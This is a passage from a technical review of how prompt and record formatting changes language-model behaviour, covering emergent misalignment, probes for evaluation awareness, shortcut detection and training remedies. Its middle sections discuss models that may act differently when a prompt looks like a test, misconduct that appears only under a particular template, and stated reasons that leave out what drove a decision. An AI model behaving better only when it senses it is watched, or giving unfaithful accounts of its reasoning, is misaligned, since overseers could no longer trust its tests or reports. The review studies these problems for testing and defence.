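These experiments changed the test prompts, while Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of the training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music as code, and insecure code as advice. For example, a stated preference for out-of-tune recorder solos became a function that returns that preference. Training on the rewritten data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the original data.

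Their explanation is that advice resembles the test questions more closely than code does. But they report drops for all three datasets, apparently including the one rewritten from code to advice, where this explanation predicts a rise. The rewriting may also have changed the content. In their example of insecure code rewritten as advice, the answer includes the claim that fixing the flaw would be "unnecessary fussiness", which isn't in the code version.

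Comparing the models' internal activations gives more direct evidence that format matters. Li and colleagues calculated a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model, a list of numbers that represents how its activations differ between misaligned and normal answers. In Qwen2.5-32B, changing the format of the fine-tuning data altered this direction more than changing the subject did. The directions from medical advice and artistic tastes had a cosine similarity of 0.80 when both datasets were in chat form, while the directions from medical advice in chat form and the same advice in code form had a similarity of only 0.46.

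Li and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would bring out the misbehaviour. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations h(x) for each test prompt x and the average activations μ for the training prompts. The distance between the two is

$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h(x), \mu\big).$$

Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it compares averages for groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer of each model that gave the best result.

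A prompt's distance from the training data didn't predict the effect of trivial edits. When the researchers added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, the spread in harmfulness between versions of the same question averaged 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. The correlation with distance was at most 0.12 in absolute value. A more detailed predictor, fitted to the models' scores on other prompts, reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, so the effects were partly predictable.

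### Does the model recognise a test, or only its layout?

If a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, safety tests will overstate how well it behaves in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. But test questions tend to come in fixed layouts, such as multiple choice, while ordinary users write freely, so a probe could do well by detecting only the layout.

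Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing format with context. The prompts came from published benchmarks and from real users' chats. A language model rewrote some of the chats as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of a dialogue-reasoning dataset served as casual test prompts. The table gives the percentage of each group that probes on Llama-3.1-8B labelled as tests:

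| Probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe, trained only on benchmark-format tests and casual chats as in earlier research, sorted nearly everything by format. Rewriting the chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect. The probe learned this formatting shortcut, so the result doesn't show how Llama itself behaves.

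The paired probe, which was trained on all four groups, got both of the difficult ones right. Devbunova concludes that the activations contain a signal about context, which a probe can find once format no longer predicts the answer. That may be right, but the probe could also have learned to recognise the datasets, since the prompts used to test it came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and the opening line of a dialogue isn't obviously a test. A stricter check would use test questions and chats from new sources.

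*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models directly to distinguish tests from real use, and found that much of their apparent skill came from the format. On ordinary transcripts, the best model had an AUC of 0.714. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best AUC was 0.622, and Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance.

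On another set of prompts, rewriting the text cut Gemma's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the model's activations for the original wording could still tell the rewritten prompts apart, with an AUC of at least 0.98. The rewriting preserved the subject matter, so the probe may have relied on that rather than on any recognition of a test.

Nayan and colleagues also measured whether a test-like prompt changes behaviour. Telling 35 models that a harmful request was real lowered their average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and telling them that somebody would grade the response lowered it to 13.2%. These changes show that a model's belief about its situation can affect its conduct, so a layout that misleads a model about its situation could matter. They aren't examples of format sensitivity, because both statements add information to the prompt.

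Larger models may rely less on layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to label prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the task's format or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion parameters, about 60% did, and roughly 35% involved remembering a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

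The trend is plausible, but the evidence has several gaps. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, and artificial-looking details, such as an invented website, are content as much as format. In a separate test, Singh and Chaudhary edited test-like features out of prompts that the models had labelled as tests. The edits changed the verdict on 46.5% of prompts for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 56.0% for the 4-billion version and 40.5% for the 12-billion version, so the rate did not fall steadily with model size. The study also included no model close in size to the leading models of 2026.

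### Choices in JSON

Asking for structured output can change what a model chooses even when there is no wrong answer. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave the models 31 short requests, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", first in plain chat and then with an instruction to reply in a particular format. In plain chat, 41% of the answers to "Pick a word" were "serendipity". Asking for JSON raised that share to 64% and reduced the number of different words from 52 to 36.

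To measure this over all the requests, Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of the other models' answers that were the same. An answer that matches half of the others scores 1 bit, and one that matches an eighth scores 3 bits. The average fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON, and XML had a similar effect. YAML and CSV had no significant effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets raised the average by 0.13 bits.

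The score measures how far a model's answers differ from those of other models. JSON mainly moved the models towards the same popular answers, while the variety within each model's answers hardly changed. Only six models individually changed by a statistically significant amount, and all six moved towards the popular answers. JSON could also change a model's most common answer. Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean as its colour in 20 attempts in chat, but chose it every time in JSON.

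Parikh suspects that training in tool use is the cause, because models normally write their tool calls in JSON or XML. This would explain why CSV and YAML had little effect overall. However, both also made "serendipity" more common, so text in the training data may contribute too. Forcing a valid JSON structure lowered the average by only 0.03 bits more than asking for JSON did, so the software that enforces a format isn't the main cause. Parikh used only one wording for each format, and other wordings might give different results.

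Less variety does no harm in a field with one correct value, such as a patient's age. It could matter if a hospital used a model to invent patients for testing its software, because the patients might share jobs and hobbies more often if the model wrote them in JSON rather than prose. Agents might also favour the same popular tools, but Parikh didn't test this.

### From chat prompts to records

Most of these experiments used chat prompts, and the researchers deliberately added the cues that produced the misalignment results. They did not fine-tune any model on harmful examples formatted as patient charts, loan applications or tool replies. A rate such as 22% therefore can't be used to estimate how often a hospital's model would misbehave.

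Some cues arise without anyone planting them. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all its training data. Part of that data taught the model to extract information from text, with headings such as "Context:" and very short answers. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this style, without asking for short answers, Tülu 3 wrote 70% less and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, barely changed. Tülu 3 had apparently learned to treat the headings as a signal to answer without working through the problem.

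Another part of the data paired LaTeX with calls to a mathematics program that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX markup to ordinary mathematics questions increased these calls by 50%, and the model made up the program's output. Murray and colleagues also found about 250 training examples that correctly deny a false claim about an inventor. Tülu 3 had learned to deny true claims in the same form, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Training new models with fewer of these examples reduced the false denials, which is good evidence that the examples caused them.

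Prompts that contain serialized records often use extraction headings, so this is the closest of these results to a hospital's situation. A chart under the heading "Context:" could make a model like Tülu 3 answer quickly, where the same facts in a doctor's message would lead it to reason. The effect on harmful conduct is less certain, but a record's template is a very regular cue because the same headings and delimiters appear in every example. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on charts with careless or dishonest summaries, the bad behaviour might appear only when a prompt uses that template.

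If a record's format triggers misconduct, chat-based safety tests could miss it. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic in which safety training removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. The agent tests differed from the chat-like ones in task as well as format, so formatting may explain only a small part of the result. A hospital should still run its safety tests in the template it will use in practice, with real headings and empty fields, as well as in ordinary chat.

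## How can format-driven behaviour be detected?

A reading failure, an unstable answer and a learned shortcut can all cause the same wrong decision, and no single test can distinguish them. The training data are a sensible place to start, because a model can't learn a link between format and outcome from fine-tuning if the data don't contain one.

### What formatting alone can predict

A format-only baseline is a simple classifier that receives only formatting features, such as the number of line breaks, curly brackets and "null"s in each record. If it predicts the outcomes of held-out records better than chance, the formatting contains a cue that a larger model could also learn. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different death rates, the template alone gave an AUC of 0.67.

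Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found a much stronger cue in real data. They examined ten sets of scientific texts that researchers use to test detectors of machine-written text. On three sets of abstracts, the frequencies of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes were enough to separate human from machine-written abstracts with an AUC of 0.943 to 0.997. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, whereas most of the machine-written ones were a single block of text. In one set, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine-written ones.

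A high score from a classifier that uses only surface features is a warning about the data, but it doesn't show that any particular model uses the cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained DeBERTa, a text classifier whose tokenizer discards extra spaces, on the same three sets. Its average F1 was only 0.77 to 0.82, while a classifier with 27 surface features reached 0.95 or more. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes the same point about natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence beat chance, but models trained on both sentences still made good use of the first.

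A low score from a partial-input baseline doesn't show that the data is free of formatting cues, because a cue may lie in a combination of features that the baseline doesn't capture. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a classifier that scored 70.1% on natural language inference from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when given one word from the first as well. In patient records, "null" might predict death only when it appears in the lactate field, and a baseline that counts all the "null"s together could miss that. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark for financial misinformation, reports that a surface-only classifier did far worse than the median language model. The features it measured (length, punctuation, numbers and shared words) are therefore unlikely to explain the models' success, but other cues still could.

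The choice of features also affects what a high score means. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell true answers from false ones using six features, including length, hedging and negation, without looking at the questions. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where invented answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it was 0.715, and most of that came from negation. They point out that a negative answer is often appropriate when the question contains a misconception, so negation there partly reflects the answer's content.

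Empty fields in a patient's record raise the same difficulty. A hospital could run one baseline on template artefacts alone and another that also uses record length and missing fields. If only the second scores well, the length or missing fields may be a real sign of illness.

### Comparing the same records in two renderings

Paired re-rendering tests the model itself. Suppose a lender gives a model 1,000 loan files twice, once as JSON and once as "name: value" lines, and gets these decisions:

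| | Lines: approve | Lines: deny |
|---|---|---|
| JSON: approve | 545 | 55 |
| JSON: deny | 25 | 375 |

The model decides 80 files differently. McNemar's test ignores the 920 files with the same decision and asks whether the changes lean in one direction. If the layout had no effect on the approval rate, about 40 changes would go each way. With b = 55 changes from approve to deny and c = 25 the other way, the statistic is

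$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(55-25)^2}{80} = 11.25.$$

The fall in the approval rate from 60% to 57% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0008).

McNemar's test doesn't measure how many applicants are affected. If 40 files had changed in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even though 80 applicants would have received a different decision. The lender therefore also has to compare the flip rate with the model's ordinary randomness. If the model changes 20 decisions when it processes the same JSON files again, the noise floor is 2%, compared with a flip rate of 8% between layouts.

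The lender can check that gap with McNemar's test too, by counting the files that changed only between layouts and those that changed only between the identical runs. The statistic is between 36 and 60, depending on how many files changed in both comparisons, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Repeating the "name: value" version also helps, because one layout can be noisier than the other. If repeating it changed 80 decisions, that layout's randomness could account for all 80 differences between the layouts.

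Neither the shift in approvals nor the flip rate proves that the model learned a shortcut. The model may instead be worse at locating an applicant's income in one layout and deny the loan when the income is unclear. The comparison doesn't examine the training data, so it can't show that either layout accompanied denials there.

Many studies of prompts run each prompt only once. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimate that harmless edits to a prompt, such as typos and extra spaces, account for up to half of the variation in whether a model answers correctly. They describe this share as an upper bound because, with one run per prompt, it may include random variation between runs. That random variation could be substantial. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34% of the variation in models'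 output to repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt.

Repeat runs also make a test more sensitive. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on 164 programming problems. With one run per problem and no pairing, two models had to differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference was statistically significant. Pairing the answers problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4. The same statistics apply when comparing one model's answers across two renderings of the same records. A lender with only a few hundred files could therefore detect much smaller formatting effects by running each file several times.

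### Metamorphic testing

Software engineers call this kind of comparison metamorphic testing. They change the input in a way that should either leave the output the same or change it in a known way, then check whether the output behaves as expected. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it is useful for predictions. On the day of discharge, for example, nobody knows whether a patient will be back within 30 days.

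*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collects 191 such rules for language tasks. It implements 36 of them in software and uses them to run about 560,000 tests on three models. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which describes the same experiment, the models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average and in up to 80% for individual rules. Some of these failures were false alarms, because a paraphrase or a misspelling can change the meaning of a sentence.

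This is largely not a problem for records, since a program can read both renderings back and confirm that they contain the same fields and values. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a looser check for prose, which requires only that the letters and digits stay the same. Their check wouldn't be safe for a patient's record, because it would treat 1.40 and 140 as identical.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest metamorphic test with structured inputs, reported in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*. They uploaded the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV files to four commercial document services, based on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long. The 1,000 cases came from medical exam questions, constructed health records, hypothetical decisions about people and a bank's credit card data. Running every combination three times produced 48,000 results. They tested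 three rules, which were that changing the format should not alter the model's decision, the evidence it cites, or how consistent its decisions are across runs.

In 41% of comparisons, at least two of the four formats led to different decisions. This isn't comparable to the lender's 8%, because four formats make six pairs and a difference in any one pair counts. The 41% also includes ordinary variation between runs, which was sometimes very large. On the health records, the GPT-4o service gave the same decision in all three runs for more than 95% of cases with text, Markdown or JSON, but only 14% with CSV.

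Its accuracy on those records was 28.8 percentage points lower with CSV than with plain text. If just one of the three runs had been wrong for each of the 86% of cases with inconsistent decisions, accuracy would have fallen by 86/3 ≈ 28.7 points. The drop could therefore have come from a service that sometimes failed to process the CSV file, rather than from a model that consistently judged CSV records differently.

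Many individual decisions again changed even though the average scores were similar. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 55.4% of the medical exam questions correctly with Markdown and 57.2% with JSON, but its decisions differed between the two formats on 16.1% of the questions.

These tests cover the whole service, including the software that extracts text from a file for the model. A hospital needs their results before it buys such a service, but they are weak evidence about the model because some of the errors may have occurred before the text reached it.

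### Separating the template from the patients

To find out whether a model treats a template as evidence, a tester can vary the template and the patients independently. In the two-hospital example, that means printing every patient's record in both templates. Suppose the model's average predicted risk of death is:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A's patients | 20% | 14% |
| Hospital B's patients | 11% | 5% |

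With ordinary records, we would see only the 20% for hospital A and the 5% for hospital B. The crossed design attributes 6 points of this 15-point gap to the template and 9 to the patients. The template moves predictions in the direction of the past death rate associated with it, as would be expected of a shortcut. A reading failure would more likely cause errors in both directions.

The direction of the shift in predicted risk isn't conclusive, because template A might make high values easier to notice. A stronger check is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same patients with the two templates swapped. If template B now raises the predicted risk, the link between template and risk in the training data caused the shift.

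Voznyuk and Grabovoy used a design of this kind on three public detectors of machine-written text. They gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation typical of human ones, without changing any words. As a placebo, they also reformatted each abstract in the typical machine style to measure how much any reformatting disturbs a detector. The human format reversed 42 to 58% of the most sensitive detector's correct decisions beyond the placebo's effect.

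That percentage applies only to the 32 to 44% of machine-written abstracts that the detector initially caught. Across all machine-written abstracts, its average score for "machine-written" fell by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores of a detector trained to resist paraphrasing barely changed.

One of the ten sets was a useful control because some of its machine-written texts had line breaks and none of its human texts did. In this set, applying the human format, which has no line breaks, raised the sensitive detector's "machine-written" score relative to the placebo. The detector apparently treated line breaks as a sign of human writing even though only machine-written texts had them here. Since none of the three detectors had been trained on these sets, the experiment doesn't show where this association came from.

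Changing a whole template at once doesn't show which part of it affects the model. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?*, gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 psychological theories with identical core statements, written either as connected prose or as bulleted instructions with labels in capitals. Panossian used public random numbers to assign the versions. In two experiments with 320 requests each, the bulleted version did not make the two models' programs reliably more similar. It passed only 19 of 108 checks that Panossian had fixed in advance. Even a positive result couldn't have shown whether the labels, the capitals or the bullets were responsible. A hospital that finds an effect should therefore change the headings, delimiters and placeholders one at a time.

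A cruder test is to fill both templates with the same average values and check whether the predictions still come out near 20% and 5%. If they do, the template is enough to produce them, although the model might rely on it much less when real values are available. A completely blank record is a poor choice because it looks unlike anything in training, and its gaps may suggest that the patient had no tests.

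A tester can also make the content contradict the template. They might put healthy patients in template A and critically ill ones in template B, much as Shaib and colleagues put questions into the wrong domain's grammar. If the predictions still follow the template, the shortcut is strong enough to override obvious clinical signs. The test should also include borderline cases, because the template may affect those even when the predictions for clear cases follow the patients' condition.

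### Planting a cue to test the test

Finding no shortcut is reassuring only if the tests could have detected one. To check this, a hospital can add a harmless line such as "Export batch 7" to 80% of the training records of patients who died and 20% of the others, fine-tune a copy of the model on these records, and run the same tests. If the tests miss the planted line, they could also miss a real shortcut. Repeating this with a weaker association between the line and death shows how small an effect the tests can detect, and adding the line at random shows how often they raise a false alarm.

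*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated search for factors that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. A language model suggests possible factors and edits each application to strengthen or remove them, and McNemar's test then shows whether the decisions shift. The researchers used planted biases to check the search.

To check the search, researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise 20 factors, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, identified the direction of each one correctly, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It would probably find fewer natural biases, because an explicit instruction likely has a stronger effect than a weak correlation in training data.

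### UNMASK

The tests so far require someone to guess which features matter. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the guessing as well as the checking, for models that classify text. Their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
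2. The system runs this code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. The association has to hold again in a part of the data that the system set aside.
3. The system looks at examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier chooses that label unusually often there, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label.
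5. The system measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the pattern's usual label.

For an original text x and its edited version x′, the change is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x),$$

where y is the label that usually accompanies the pattern. The system counts a pattern as a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

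Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on BERT and RoBERTa, two small text classifiers from before the era of chatbots. On MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and ten survived the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. These are some of them, with the change in BERT's probability in percentage points:

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change | Shortcut in BERT? | Shortcut in RoBERTa? |
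|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Only one of the sentences has a negative word such as "none", and the other has an absolute such as "all" | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
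| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio measures how many times higher the odds of the label are when the pattern is present than when it is absent. Two classifiers trained on the same data relied on different patterns, so an association in the data isn't enough to predict which patterns a model will use.

Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last pattern as evidence of this, since it had the strongest association but neither classifier passed the threshold. That is less convincing because the test had only 27 usable pairs, compared with 421 for negation. The edits lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, nearly as much as for negation, but by the paper's estimate, a test that small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

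The control test used film reviews, where the classifier should use words such as "superb" and "terrible". BERT's predictions barely changed when GPT-4o replaced such words without changing the review's verdict. Of the 13 patterns the system tested, it reported none as shortcuts.

The results on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, are harder to interpret. Both classifiers relied on all ten patterns. Six of these involved words for religious, racial or other groups, and mentioning a group shouldn't make a comment toxic. Another pattern was the presence of insults such as "idiot". Removing the insults lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points, but an insult is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. A person therefore still has to decide whether a classifier should use the patterns the system finds.

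The edits were fairly reliable, leaving the correct label unchanged in 94 of 100 checked by hand. A complete run on MNLI cost $9.54 in language model fees. However, the system often removes several patterns in one edit, so the measured change may exaggerate the effect of each.

Ravuru and Srivastava found that length, list items and Markdown markers helped to predict which reply was preferred in a set of preferences between chatbot replies. This is their closest result to the question, but they didn't test records or check whether any model relied on these cues.

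UNMASK should be easier to apply to records than to sentences. One line of code can count "null"s or curly brackets, and a program can reprint the record without them, which avoids the risk of having a language model edit it. The program could also change one feature at a time, which would remove the uncertainty about joint effects.

### New templates, new sites and new versions

Test data should come from templates, hospitals or software versions that are absent from the training data, because records held out at random contain the same cues as the training records. Even a separately published dataset may not be independent. Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. The six features in their study predicted the labels of those examples with an AUC of 0.971, so a model that had learned the length cue would also do well on HaluBench.

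A change in data collection can expose such a cue. In one of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's sets, a double space identified human abstracts almost perfectly. It was nearly useless in a later set from the same family, where it occurred in 4.3% of human texts and 6.8% of machine-written ones. Line breaks still gave a strong signal in the later set, at 90.6% against 26.3%, so a detector that used them would have seemed reliable there, while one that used double spaces would have failed.

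Testing a model on records from a new hospital changes the patients as well as the format, so the cleanest comparison is to print the old hospital's records with the new hospital's software. Even then, poor results may only mean that the template is unfamiliar.

Once a model is in use, a lender or hospital can keep a fixed set of records and rerun the model on them whenever someone changes a template or a tool's schema. It should test both the old and new versions of the template or schema on the day of the change, because the provider of a hosted model may have updated the model since the last run. An agent should be tested in a copy of the system that can't send real emails, and the test should compare the chosen tool and its arguments as well as the final answer. This comparison will show, for example, whether the agent switches to another email tool when a vendor renames "to" as "recipient_id".

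A random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no example of a problem that affects one record in 1,000, so it is better to include unusual records on purpose, such as very long ones and ones with many empty fields. A replay also detects only differences between versions. If both versions print "null" for missing values, a model that misuses "null" will give the same wrong answers before and after the change.

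### Looking inside the model

When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually trace the failure to a line of code. *From Untestable to Testable* points out that in a language model, the cause may lie in billions of weights. Researchers have several ways to look for it, but most need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their strongest models.

Attention scores are the weakest evidence of format-driven behaviour. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius found that Llama-3-8B gave the most attention to the first and last examples in the prompt, but they didn't alter the attention scores to see whether its predictions would change. Strong attention to a curly bracket could help the model find where a record begins.

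A probe shows what information the activations contain. *TRL-BENCH* (Pang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains simple classifiers on the internal representations of tables to test what information can be recovered from them. A probe for the template would almost certainly succeed, because a model has to distinguish JSON from Markdown to read either. That success wouldn't show that the template affects the predicted risk. Probes can also learn shortcuts, as Devbunova's did when it sorted prompts by layout.

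Interventions come closer to showing a cause. A researcher can run the same patient's record through the model in both templates, copy one layer's activations from the template A run into the template B run, and see whether the prediction moves towards the one for template A. If it does, that layer carries information that contributes to the difference between the predictions. This information must come from the template, since the patient is the same in both runs, but the model could be misreading one of the templates rather than using a shortcut.

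Another approach is to erase the part of the activations that represents a feature, but this can damage the model in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava tried it as a remedy for shortcuts, and it lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions by about 15 points. On film reviews, they erased the directions for eight word patterns that BERT hadn't relied on in the editing test, and accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. The erasure result alone would have suggested that those patterns were essential. Erasing random directions of the same size would show how much of such a drop is general damage.

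For a hospital, changing the template and watching the predictions takes less work than intervening on the model's internals, and it shows more directly whether the format affects those predictions. Interventions are more useful afterwards, for finding where in the model a known effect arises.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A model's explanation of its decision may leave out a factor that changed the decision. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the models cited it in at most 30% of the cases where it changed the decision.

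Two of the factors that affected loan decisions without the models mentioning them were about how an application was written. A more formal tone raised the approval rate by 3.3 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and 4.4 for Gemma 3 27B. Signs of good English raised it by 2.1 to 4.8 points in three models. Both factors involve wording rather than templates. The edits may also have changed more than the tone, although the researchers had already discarded 42% of the proposed factors for that reason. Still, a model that doesn't mention tone probably wouldn't mention a table's delimiters either.

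A change of format can also change the reasons a model gives for its prediction. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, Gemini predicted that a credit card customer would default when the data was in Markdown, and cited a late payment and the customer's balance. When the same data was in JSON, it predicted no default, and cited the customer's age, sex and marital status. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the format had affected the prediction.

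Overall, the cited evidence changed substantially in 25% of cases, and in about a third of those the decision stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues measured this by sorting the evidence into categories by keyword, and they didn't subtract the changes that would occur between two runs in the same format.

A model's mention of a factor doesn't prove that the factor affected its decision. When deciding on loans, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and then called it irrelevant. If a model wrote that a record was in JSON, only a comparison with its decision on the same record in another format could show whether the format had influenced it.

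## What reduces reliance on formatting, and what does it cost?

Developers can change the training data, how they query the model, the model's design, or the software around it. Some of these changes reduce the model's dependence on formatting, while others only hide it.

### Printing every source in every template

In the example of two hospitals with different death rates, the template predicts death because each hospital always uses its own. The most direct remedy is to print every training record in both templates. Each template then has the same patients and the same 12.5% death rate, so the template no longer predicts death, either alone or when combined with the rest of the record. This satisfies the condition I(Y; T | X) = 0. Printing each record once, in a template chosen at random, has nearly the same effect without doubling the data.

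Reprinting all records in one template can make a model less accurate on familiar data. If hospital A's patients are sicker in ways their records don't show, a model that can't tell the hospitals apart will underestimate their risk. Adding a field that names the hospital keeps that information. Reprinting also removes only the clues that come from the template, so if hospital A orders more lactate tests, the model may still identify its patients. And developers can reprint only the data they control, which rarely includes the text a model was pretrained on.

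Aissi and colleagues' agents became more consistent after training on several wordings, but training on one wording doesn't always make a model depend on it. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models trained on a single template to draw random samples from a stated probability distribution. Their results varied less across four versions of the prompt than before training. The smallest models still had the most trouble with a JSON version.

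### Shuffling the fields

Shuffling fields reduces reliance on their order, just as reprinting records reduces reliance on templates. *MoMaTune* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested shuffling on 169,285 records from eight public datasets, in which 339 of the 340 fields are numerical. The model first learns to predict every token of records without labels, written in the form "<fat: 3.4>", and then learns to predict the label.

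In the shuffled version, the first stage used ten random field orders for each record. This required ten times as many training updates, so the researchers also trained a model on the original order for just as long. The table shows a 27-billion-parameter model's results after the first stage, averaged over three datasets. The prediction score combines AUC with R² (the share of variation explained) for simple predictors that use the model's internal representations. The last column gives the share of hidden values the model filled in to within 10%.

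| First-stage training | Prediction score | Values filled in (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.903 | 21.5 |
| Original order | 0.933 | 47.6 |
| Original order, 10 times the updates | 0.920 | 47.9 |
| Shuffled, 10 times the updates | 0.936 | 61.3 |

Shuffling clearly helped the model fill in values, but for prediction it beat ordinary training, which used much less compute, by only 0.003. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and all eight datasets, shuffling scored 0.739, while training for just as long on the original order scored 0.744.

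Even the gain in filling in values may have little to do with order. The training software cut every record off at 512 tokens, which left room for only about 36 of the 50 fields in MiniBooNE, a physics dataset. Training on the original order therefore always left out the last fields, whereas shuffling changed which fields were included each time.

The smaller model's results are consistent with this explanation. On the four datasets whose records were short enough to fit, it filled in 54% of values with or without shuffling. On the other four, shuffling raised the figure from 27% to 36%. Longer records also have more possible orders, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

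In the second stage, returning to the original field order worked better than continuing to shuffle (0.753 against 0.741), but the test records were also in the original order, which favours that choice. None of these scores measures whether a prediction stays the same when the fields move, and Lyu, Zhang and colleagues describe shuffling as a change to the data, not a test of invariance.

An optional step called Match trains for stability directly by pulling together the model's representations of two partial versions of the same record. With Match alone, missing fields barely changed the smaller model's representations, but its prediction score fell to 0.614, below the 0.688 it had before any training. A model can be perfectly stable by representing all records alike, but then it cannot use the differences between them to make predictions.

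When combined with the ordinary first stage, Match helped if the two versions came from shuffled records and shared many fields. It raised the AUC from 0.719 to 0.758 for predictions based on half a record. When the two versions had no fields in common, it lowered the AUC from 0.584 to 0.533, perhaps because it suppressed information that only one version contained.

Shuffling can also destroy information. Creatinine readings of 0.9, 1.4 and 2.1, in test order, suggest failing kidneys. Without dates, the same readings shuffled to 1.4, 2.1 and 0.9 could belong to a recovering patient. A developer can attach a date to every reading, or shuffle the fields within each visit and leave the visits in order. Adding dates preserves the information, but the model has to sort the readings itself.

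### Rewards that ignore column order

In *TabXLLM*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) built column shuffling into reinforcement learning. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and wrote each record in four column orders. The model gave five answers for each order. For classification questions, a correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format received 0.1, and anything else received 0.

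The method compares each answer with the others for the same column order, which gives Â⁽¹⁾, and with all 20 answers, which gives Â⁽²⁾. Both measure how many standard deviations the reward is above or below the group's average. Training then uses

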